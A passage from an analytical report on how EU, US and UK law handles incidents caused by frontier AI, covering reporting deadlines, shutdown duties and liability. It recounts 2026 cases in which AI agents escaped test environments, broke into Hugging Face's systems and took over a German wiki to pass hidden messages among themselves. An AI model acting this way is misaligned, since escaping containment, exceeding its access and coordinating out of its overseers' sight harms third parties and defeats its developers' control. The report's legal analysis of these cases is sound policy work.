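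The draft treats software updates, configuration changes, edits to log files and the disabling of monitoring tools as possible alterations of the system. This could conflict with the need for an urgent repair, since a patch can destroy evidence of the fault. However, Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities but not to wait for their permission, so a company could send a notice, copy the logs and then install the patch.

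### The Code of Practice

Article 55 sets no reporting deadline in days and relies on a definition of "serious incident" that covers AI systems, not models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills much of these gaps. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Its ninth safety commitment covers serious incidents, and the Commission published a template for reporting them on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

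The deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out, resemble those in Article 73:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations

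The periods run from when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. This starting point is clearer than the one in Article 73, but it gives more time to a company that is slow to trace an incident to its model.

The signatory then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A report should cover the dates, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the company's response and, as far as the company can establish it, the root cause. The level of detail depends on how severe the incident was. The company has to meet the reporting dates but does not have to find the cause by any of them, which suits an investigation whose length nobody can predict.

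Signing the Code of Practice gives a provider a recognised way to show that it complies with Article 55, but only formal EU standards can create a legal presumption of compliance. A provider that has not signed must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Missing one of the Code's deadlines is not automatically a breach of the Act, but a signatory that took three weeks to report a cyberattack would struggle to show that it had acted "without undue delay". The Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

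The Code's drafters tried to make reporting less risky for companies. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) quotes a recital in which signatories recognise that reporting an incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". Hennis also points out that the Code uses the term "near miss", which the Act does not. A near miss can require a signatory to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model, but the Code sets no deadline for reporting a near miss by itself. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of EU and Californian law by Gomez and colleagues, which found the same gap and also found no mechanism for combining related incidents that are each too small to report.

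### The 2026 incidents under these rules

Commission officials said on 31 July 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion the day after discovering it, so it must have told the Commission within about a day, well within the Code's five-day limit for cyberattacks. Anthropic disclosed its first three intrusions at least six days after finding them, so the officials' account does not show whether it met that limit, or whether either company's first contact was a formal incident report.

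It is less clear that OpenAI had anything to report under the Act's own definition of a serious incident. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face continued to operate, and if the draft guidance's test applies, the intrusion probably did not cause serious harm to property. The intrusion fits the Code's category for cyberattacks much better. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

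The second case concerned a dormant German-language wiki. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken it over in the spring and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* recounts that OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September, weeks after its leaders learned of it, and called it misalignment, meaning that the agents had behaved in ways the company did not intend. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, then confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when.

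Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay. Neither side has said which provision OpenAI filed under. Hennis found that the episode did not obviously qualify as a serious incident, because it caused no apparent death, disruption, rights violation or serious damage. TNW notes that no reporting period obviously applies when a model misbehaves without causing concrete harm. OpenAI might have owed a report within five days if taking over the wiki counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, but it may also have reported voluntarily. Regnier's remark that such reports are "not just a tick-box" suggests that the Commission will expect precise corrective measures either way.

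Reporting deadlines would not have helped anyone find the wiki sooner. The Code is more useful here because it lists public forums among the places signatories may monitor for signs of how their models behave. Monitoring forums is one optional method, so a company that did not do it has not necessarily broken its commitment. But a company whose agents had already used message boards to coordinate would struggle to explain why it did not look for other boards.

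### Whether the Act covers models still in testing

All of this assumes the Act applied to the models involved. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model on the market or into service, and IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Act did not cover the research prototype involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. That argument would be weaker for the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, if it was already available in the EU at the time.

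The European Commission told MLex (2026) in September that internal use of a model might count as putting it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. The argument about internal use draws on Recital 97 of the AI Act. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that when a provider builds a model into its own system and puts that system into service, it has normally put the model on the market too. There is an exception for purely internal uses, but not for models with systemic risk.

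But that argument depends on the company having put a system into service, which the Act defines to include a company's own use of a system "in the Union" for its intended purpose. An American laboratory that tests a prototype on American servers can say that it has not used the system in the Union or for its intended purpose.

In October, however, a Commission official said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model left its test environment and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, likewise told MLex that the exemption cannot create a "regulatory black hole" for agents that escape into the real world.

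This fits the Act's purpose better than its wording. Putting a model on the market means supplying it in the course of business, and OpenAI did not supply anything when its agents broke out. The Act excludes real-world testing from the research exemption, but it uses that term for trials that a company plans, and these tests were supposed to stay inside a closed environment. If a company never chose to let a model leave the laboratory, it seems to have the stronger argument on the text. EU courts often give weight to a law's purpose, though, so the Commission could still win.

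Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said that case-by-case assessment was "not enough for legal certainty". He wants the Act updated if the exemption turns out to be broad. The incidents of 2026 support his view because the risk appeared before any release.

### Information requests, orders and fines

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it was adding 38 people to the AI Office and had opened a channel for whistleblowers. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies had received formal information requests, although Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, later said that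 about ten concerned safety and about 20 copyright (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*).

In October the Commission followed up with requests about the incidents themselves. It had found the companies' voluntary information insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. It also asked whether the intrusions had affected organisations in the EU. The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 4 December 2026, although some news outlets called this an investigation. On that day Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources said that the Commission could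 treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The case would then concern the broader duty to mitigate systemic risks, which is an effort duty, rather than late reporting.

The Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself and request corrective measures. Lawyers disagree about how far these measures can go. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. According to Mondaq, it can in serious cases, and Article 93 of the Act supports this because it allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Scannell's claim that the Commission's ultimate power is to fine is better supported. The Commission can penalise a company that refuses an Article 93 request, but it cannot switch off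 a model on a server in another country.

The Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, refusing to take requested measures, or giving incomplete or misleading answers. But it can do so only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently, which softens the result duties. A provider that reports late because of an event it could not have foreseen has still broken its duty, but it should avoid a fine.

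Timing may also limit any fine for the Hugging Face intrusion. The reporting duty already applied in July 2026, but the Commission did not yet have the power to fine, and EU law generally forbids authorities from imposing a penalty that did not exist at the time of the conduct. The Commission would be safer basing a fine on failures that continued into August or on inaccurate replies to its requests.

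The July 2026 amendments give the AI Office further powers over AI systems that companies build on their own models. Officials can enter premises in the EU, question staff and order a company to keep data. The Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that refuses to comply with an order. It can also make a company's promises of improvement binding and fine the company for breaking them. A company that promised a particular outcome would then have to achieve it, even if the original duty required only effort.

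### Compensation for defective software

The AI Act does not require providers to compensate victims. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive partly fills that gap. It covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, whose application to software was uncertain.

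The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The developer is strictly liable for damage that a defect causes. If a defective AI agent on a home computer deleted a family's photographs, the family would have to prove the defect, the loss and the link between them, but it would not matter how thoroughly the developer had tested the agent.

Proving a defect still involves a judgement about standards. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts may consider how a system's ability to keep learning affects its safety, and whether it met cybersecurity requirements. Victims may find a defect hard to prove against the developer of a complex model, so the directive eases their burden. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the developer fails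 to do so. It must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim shows that it is likely.

These rules connect liability to a developer's duties after an incident. Once the high-risk rules apply, a breach of the AI Act's safety requirements could help a victim prove a defect. The victim could use the developer's investigation as evidence. This gives companies some reason to write less down, although refusing to disclose records would count against them. Developers also remain liable for defects caused by their updates or by their failure to supply a security update within their control. A company that identifies a dangerous fault and does not fix it may therefore have to pay for harm that occurs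 long after the sale.

A developer is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under the developer's control, though member states may limit this defence. The defence matters particularly for AI. It depends on the knowledge available in the field, so a developer's own ignorance of the defect is not enough. A developer could perhaps use the defence for a wholly new kind of failure, but hardly for agents that escape from test environments, because several laboratories have now published such cases.

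The directive would not have helped Hugging Face. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. OpenAI had also never put its prototype on the market. A company in Hugging Face's position must rely on contract or on national liability law, which usually requires proof of fault. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

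## US law: California's statute and the bills in Congress

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that developers have no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Under general rules that also cover AI companies, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. But these rules may not require a developer to report that its agents misbehaved in a test. The reporting duties written specifically for AI incidents come from the states, and California's have been in force since 1 January 2026.

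### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. "Large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have additional duties.

The reporting duty depends on the term "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

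- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

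This list is narrow. If a thief copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would have nothing to report under the first heading until somebody was hurt. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the heading on deception could plausibly have covered it.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be short, but it must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it in plain terms and state whether it involved internal use of a model. A large developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency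 in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Only the state's Attorney General can seek the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face this penalty.

SB 53 relies on the developer's own plan for responding to an incident. A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a "frontier AI framework", which describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The statute does not set a time for stopping a model, a standard for investigating or a test of whether a repair is good enough. The developer decides these matters, and the state can penalise it for not following its framework.

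The strictness of the duty therefore depends on how the developer words its framework. If OpenAI put its 30-minute rule for severe alerts in its framework without qualification, a pause after 40 minutes would be a violation, however sensible the delay. A competitor that promised only "appropriate and timely action" would be much harder to penalise for a day's delay. This gives companies a reason to write vaguely. Publication limits that somewhat, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare frameworks. A developer can change its framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

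The official digests reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that an earlier draft required a safety protocol describing the developer's testing procedures "in specific detail", while the enacted law requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" the listed subjects. Legislators also removed a requirement for independent compliance audits from 2030. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) rates the statute as a foundational but limited regime centred on disclosure. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* presents this regime as a deliberate first stage, in which the state gathers evidence for later regulation. That defence would be stronger if the definition of a critical safety incident covered more near misses, which supply much of the evidence a regulator could learn from.

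### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden a developer to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely, which it did in early 2026.

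New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It no longer bans deployment but requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, as in California. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. New York requires a much faster report than California but, like California, leaves the quality of the response to the developer.

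### How SB 1047 changed before its veto

California had earlier tried to set a general safety standard. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a stricter version of SB 53.

Until August 2024, the drafts required a developer's safety protocol to provide "reasonable assurance" that following it would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Critical harm included mass casualties from biological weapons, as well as cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million of damage. Auditors use that term for a high but not absolute level of confidence, and the drafts made clear that it did not mean certainty. The developer had to justify a conclusion about the outcome without guaranteeing it. A company that had taken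 every known precaution but was still unsure whether its model was safe would have struggled to give that assurance.

In August, legislators replaced the phrase with a duty to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing such a model. This based the test on the developer's conduct, as in a negligence case, rather than its confidence in the outcome. The company in the previous example would now have a good defence. The bill still prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so it did not become purely a duty of effort. Legislators also limited civil penalties mainly to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under the earlier text, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty for inadequate precautions before anything went wrong.

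One result duty survived these changes. Before training a covered model, a developer had to be able to shut it down fully and promptly. A developer that could not build a working shutdown mechanism could not start training, however hard it had tried. After developers of open models objected, Wiener limited this duty to models and copies that the developer still controlled.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it selected models by cost and size without considering whether they were used in risky settings, so the veto did not settle whether reasonable care was the right standard. Newsom then convened a group of experts, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. SB 53 put those recommendations into law but left out the general duty of care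 and the shutdown capability.

### The bills in Congress

Several federal proposals would bring those two duties back in different forms. None had become law by early December 2026, and any bill still pending when the current Congress ends in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

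| Proposal | Main duty | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate duty of care | Show reasonable precautions | Effort, with the developer having to supply the evidence | Under negotiation in September; no bill appears to have followed |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Report within 72 hours and obey emergency orders | Result for both | In House committees; a sponsor is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Maintain the ability to shut a system down | Result, with time to repair defects | Introduced in the House in July |
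| Anthropic's draft | Report major incidents and obey court orders | Result for both, with narrow grounds for an order | Private draft shared with members of Congress |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Put safeguards against hacking in place | Effort | Announced in October |
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Pay for harm from unsafe AI products | Mixture of reasonable care and product liability | Introduced in September 2025 |

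Reuters reported on 14 September 2026 that senators were discussing a duty of care under which AI companies would have to show that they were taking reasonable precautions. The Secretary of Commerce could ask for evidence and send government auditors to test products. The negotiators included John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

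This would be a duty of effort, but the company would bear the burden of proof, as Falstaff did. Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable. President Trump also suggested that day that existing powers were adequate, so it was doubtful that he would sign such a bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill's definition of a critical safety incident resembles California's but does not require death or injury. Under the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or any loss of control of the model would count. The bill does not define loss of control, but agents breaking out of a test and into another company's systems would be a natural example.

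A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that the incident has occurred. This is clearer than the AI Act's reference to becoming aware, because a developer could not wait until it was certain. It still leaves open whether facts known to one engineer count as known to the company. If there were an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to notify a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Penalties could reach $1 million for each day a violation continues.

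Large developers would again have to follow a published framework covering incident response. Unlike in California, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for these frameworks, and a third party would audit compliance every year. The government could set response times or rules on preserving evidence, so a developer could no longer comply just by following a vague framework.

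Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed outside verifier. The verifier would assess whether the company's safeguards were adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and would recommend corrective action if they were not. The company would have 14 days to say what it had done or planned to do, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill itself penalises a company for failing to reply but not for rejecting the recommendation, although it would require the Under Secretary to make rules on when corrective action was mandatory.

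If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict its development, deployment or internal use. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it. Provisional orders would expire after 45 days and final orders after 90, and the Secretary would have to justify the order if the developer asked for a hearing, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

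An emergency order would turn a general duty to manage risk into a specific duty to stop, and the developer could not defend itself by saying it had tried. An official would choose the required outcome based on the facts of each incident, so legislators would not have to predict it in advance. But the official has to learn the facts in time. OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face until the intrusion was over, so no Secretary could have ordered it to stop.

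As introduced, the bill would also bar states from setting their own incident reporting and audit requirements for frontier developers. The sponsors' summary names SB 53 and the RAISE Act as targets. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was preparing a version that would displace only weaker state laws and require more incident reporting. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

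### The AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would revive SB 1047's shutdown duty at the federal level. It would require companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a system from running, cut off users and shut it down. It would cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate action, including a shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied.

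The duty to be able to shut down an AI system is a result duty, since a company either can do so or cannot. Companies could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the bill's rules on emergency orders. Good-faith efforts could reduce a penalty but would not excuse the violation.

A clause near the end weakens this considerably. A "technical defect" that leads to a violation would not count as a violation if the company corrected it within 30 days of discovering it. On a literal reading, a shutdown mechanism could fail during an emergency without the company committing a violation, provided the company repaired it within that time. The clause makes sense for faults found in routine checks, but it would be safer if it did not apply once an incident had begun.

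The bill also excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing" from its definition of an incident. The text dates from 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, which began in a structured test. A court could reasonably hold that the exclusion ends when the agents leave the test environment, but the drafters could settle this by adding a sentence. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act.

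Anthropic has proposed a different approach, in which a court would decide whether to stop a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the draft would require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours. To halt a model, the department would have to show a federal judge in Washington, D.C., that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion of damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape.

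The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to stop before it could argue its case, while Anthropic's draft would let the government force a stop only after winning in court. A judge is a useful protection against an official who acts on weak evidence or for political reasons. But the agents in July needed only two days inside Hugging Face's systems, and a contested court hearing could easily take longer. Baker Botts points out that no disclosed incident has caused harm on the scale in Anthropic's draft. The power might still be usable, because the test concerns risk rather than harm already done.

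### Liability for intrusions by AI agents

Other bills concern what a company owes for the harm itself. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would extend the federal anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, to companies that build or run AI agents. That statute generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to show when a company never wanted its agents to break into computer systems.

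Hawley and Murphy's bill requires fault, although Hawley summarised the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it", which describes strict liability (MeriTalk, *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*). An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A developer would be liable, including criminally, if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and did not implement reasonable safeguards. After the disclosures of summer 2026, a leading developer could hardly deny having reason to know, so most cases would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. If they were, the developer would not be liable under the bill for an intrusion that happened anyway.

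Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. This matters because contracts cannot protect third parties. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) notes that one large provider's terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such a term may move the cost from developer to customer, but it does not bind an outside company whose systems the agent damages.

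Two broader proposals combine standards. The AI LEAD Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin, would let people sue over defective design, failure to warn and unreasonably dangerous products, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary. For some claims the test is "failure to exercise reasonable care", quoted in Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would impose a duty of care and allow claims in negligence, warranty and strict liability. It would also make contract terms unenforceable if they waive rights or unreasonably limit liability, according to Stone's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

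### Duties after sale in American tort law

Until Congress acts, most victims depend on state tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful harm. The American Law Institute, a private organisation of judges, professors and practising lawyers, summarised the rules for products in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). The Restatement is not binding, but many courts follow it. Two of its sections cover a seller's duties after the sale.

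Section 10 covers warnings. A seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after the sale if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning. Four conditions must hold:

- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
- It can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
- It can get a warning to them, and they can act on it.
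- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

This is an effort duty that becomes more demanding as warnings become easier to give. A drill manufacturer may have no idea who owns its drills ten years later. An AI company that sells access through accounts can write to every customer within the hour, so it would rarely have a good excuse for not warning them about a dangerous fault. A developer that has released its model's weights for anyone to download is closer to the drill manufacturer, because it may not know who has them.

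Section 11 covers recalls and is much narrower. A seller has to act reasonably in recalling a product only if a government directive under a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall, or if the seller has chosen to start one. The reason, according to the Institute's commentary, is that manufacturers keep making their products safer and would face enormous costs if every improvement obliged them to take back older versions. Some states go further. California's standard jury instructions, for example, allow a jury to find a manufacturer negligent for not recalling or modifying a product when a reasonable manufacturer would have done so.

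The Institute's reason applies much less to a model on the developer's own servers. The developer can replace the model without transporting products, arranging repairs or tracing owners, although a sudden change may harm customers who depend on it. Section 11 could also make the federal bills relevant in private lawsuits. If a court treated an emergency order to suspend a model as a recall directive, a developer that carried out the order carelessly might have to compensate the people harmed as well as pay a penalty to the government.

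Neither section would have helped Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not sold or distributed its prototype. Courts also disagree about when software counts as a product. Hugging Face would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim.

### What "reasonable" would mean for frontier AI

Most of these proposals rely on the word "reasonable". In a case about a surgeon or a lorry driver, a court can draw on long experience of how careful people do the job. But frontier AI has only a few developers, their methods change within months, and nobody knows which safeguards are sufficient. A developer could therefore face a penalty for failing to meet a standard that a court defined only afterwards.

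Safety advocates also worry that companies would end up defining the standard themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation and 19 other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). If courts judged each developer by what the others do, weak practice across the industry could pass as reasonable.

American courts have not generally allowed industries that much freedom. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. A court could apply the same reasoning if no laboratory had switched on a monitoring tool that all of them could afford.

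When SB 1047's wording changed in 2024, Wiener's office answered the complaint about vagueness by citing centuries of common law on reasonable care. The bill also listed factors for judges to consider: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. Companies would have known from this list what evidence to keep, but not how much safety was enough.

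The FRONTIER Act would leave more of the detail to regulators and licensed verifiers. It would require a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, a test at least as open to dispute as reasonable care, so much would depend on the regulations. The Stop Rogue AI Act would instead have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, write security standards for AI agents within a year. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would push federal contractors bidding for new work to meet them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Even a voluntary standard can influence a negligence case, because a company that ignored it would have to explain why.

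The vagueness objection is strongest against laws that would penalise a developer for failing to foresee a new kind of danger, and weaker against rules for responding to an incident that has already begun. The 2026 incidents showed some of the steps a competent developer would take, such as reading preserved evidence before restarting a test. A regulator could write those steps down without first working out how to make a model safe.

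## British safety law: "so far as is reasonably practicable"

British employers must ensure people's safety "so far as is reasonably practicable". The law requires a result, safety, but limits how much an employer must sacrifice to achieve it. Courts have applied this limit since the 1940s, and the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes a method for calculating it. The standard is therefore much more developed than the "reasonable care" standard in the American AI bills.

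### Edwards and gross disproportion

The leading case, *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), began when part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of such roads secure. CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017) explains that an owner could escape liability only by proving that preventing the breach was not reasonably practicable. The Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been too expensive, according to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*. The Court of Appeal held that the Board had not proved this and found for the miner's widow.

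Lord Justice Asquith said the owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner can omit a precaution only if the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice. A precaution is therefore still compulsory when the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs the risk. Lord Justice Tucker added that cost carries less weight as the risk grows.

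According to HSE's *Selection of charges and mode of trial*, courts do this weighing as of a time before the accident, so the fact that it happened does not make the earlier risk any larger. Some statutes use only the word "practicable", which is stricter. According to HSE's *Proving the offence*, the company must then take any necessary measure that current knowledge makes possible, whatever it costs.

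### A worked example

HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* shows how to calculate the limit for a chemical plant that will operate for 25 years. The plant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding in any year, or about 1 in 4,000 over its life. HSE multiplies the harm an explosion would do by that chance.

| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case | Value after allowing for the chance |
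|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

Eliminating the risk is therefore worth £9,283. HSE then applies a "disproportion factor", which rises with the risk but is unlikely to exceed 10 in this case, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. It would have to install a £60,000 safety system, even at more than six times the estimated benefit, but it could refuse one costing £1 million. HSE's values date from 2003, so the limit would be higher at today's prices.

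The limit depends heavily on how likely an explosion is. If the true chance were three times the estimate, the company might have to spend about £280,000. HSE warns that some inputs could be wrong by a factor of three or more, so a company that refused a £200,000 measure on the original figures would have to show that its estimates were cautious.

HSE also does not let a company use a calculation to reject established good practice unless the company's alternative is at least as effective. According to HSE's guidance on reducing risks "as low as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same test, inspectors in most cases simply compare what a company does with good practice. HSE warns in the guidance that a practice may not be good enough even if the whole industry follows it, much as Judge Hand held in the *T.J. Hooper* case. Inspectors also ignore whether a particular company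 can afford a precaution.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the yearly chance that an AI agent will break out of a test and harm someone, so a developer could not do this calculation with much confidence. But some decisions after an incident do not need precise figures. For example, reading the preserved storage before restarting the July tests would have required only staff time and some delay. OpenAI would have struggled to show that this burden was grossly disproportionate to the risk of a second intrusion.

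### What the prosecution must prove

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 extended the standard to almost every workplace. Section 2 requires employers to ensure the health, safety and welfare of their employees so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 requires them, to the same standard, to run their business without exposing other people to risks to their health or safety. Breaking either duty is a crime. Under section 40, the accused must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

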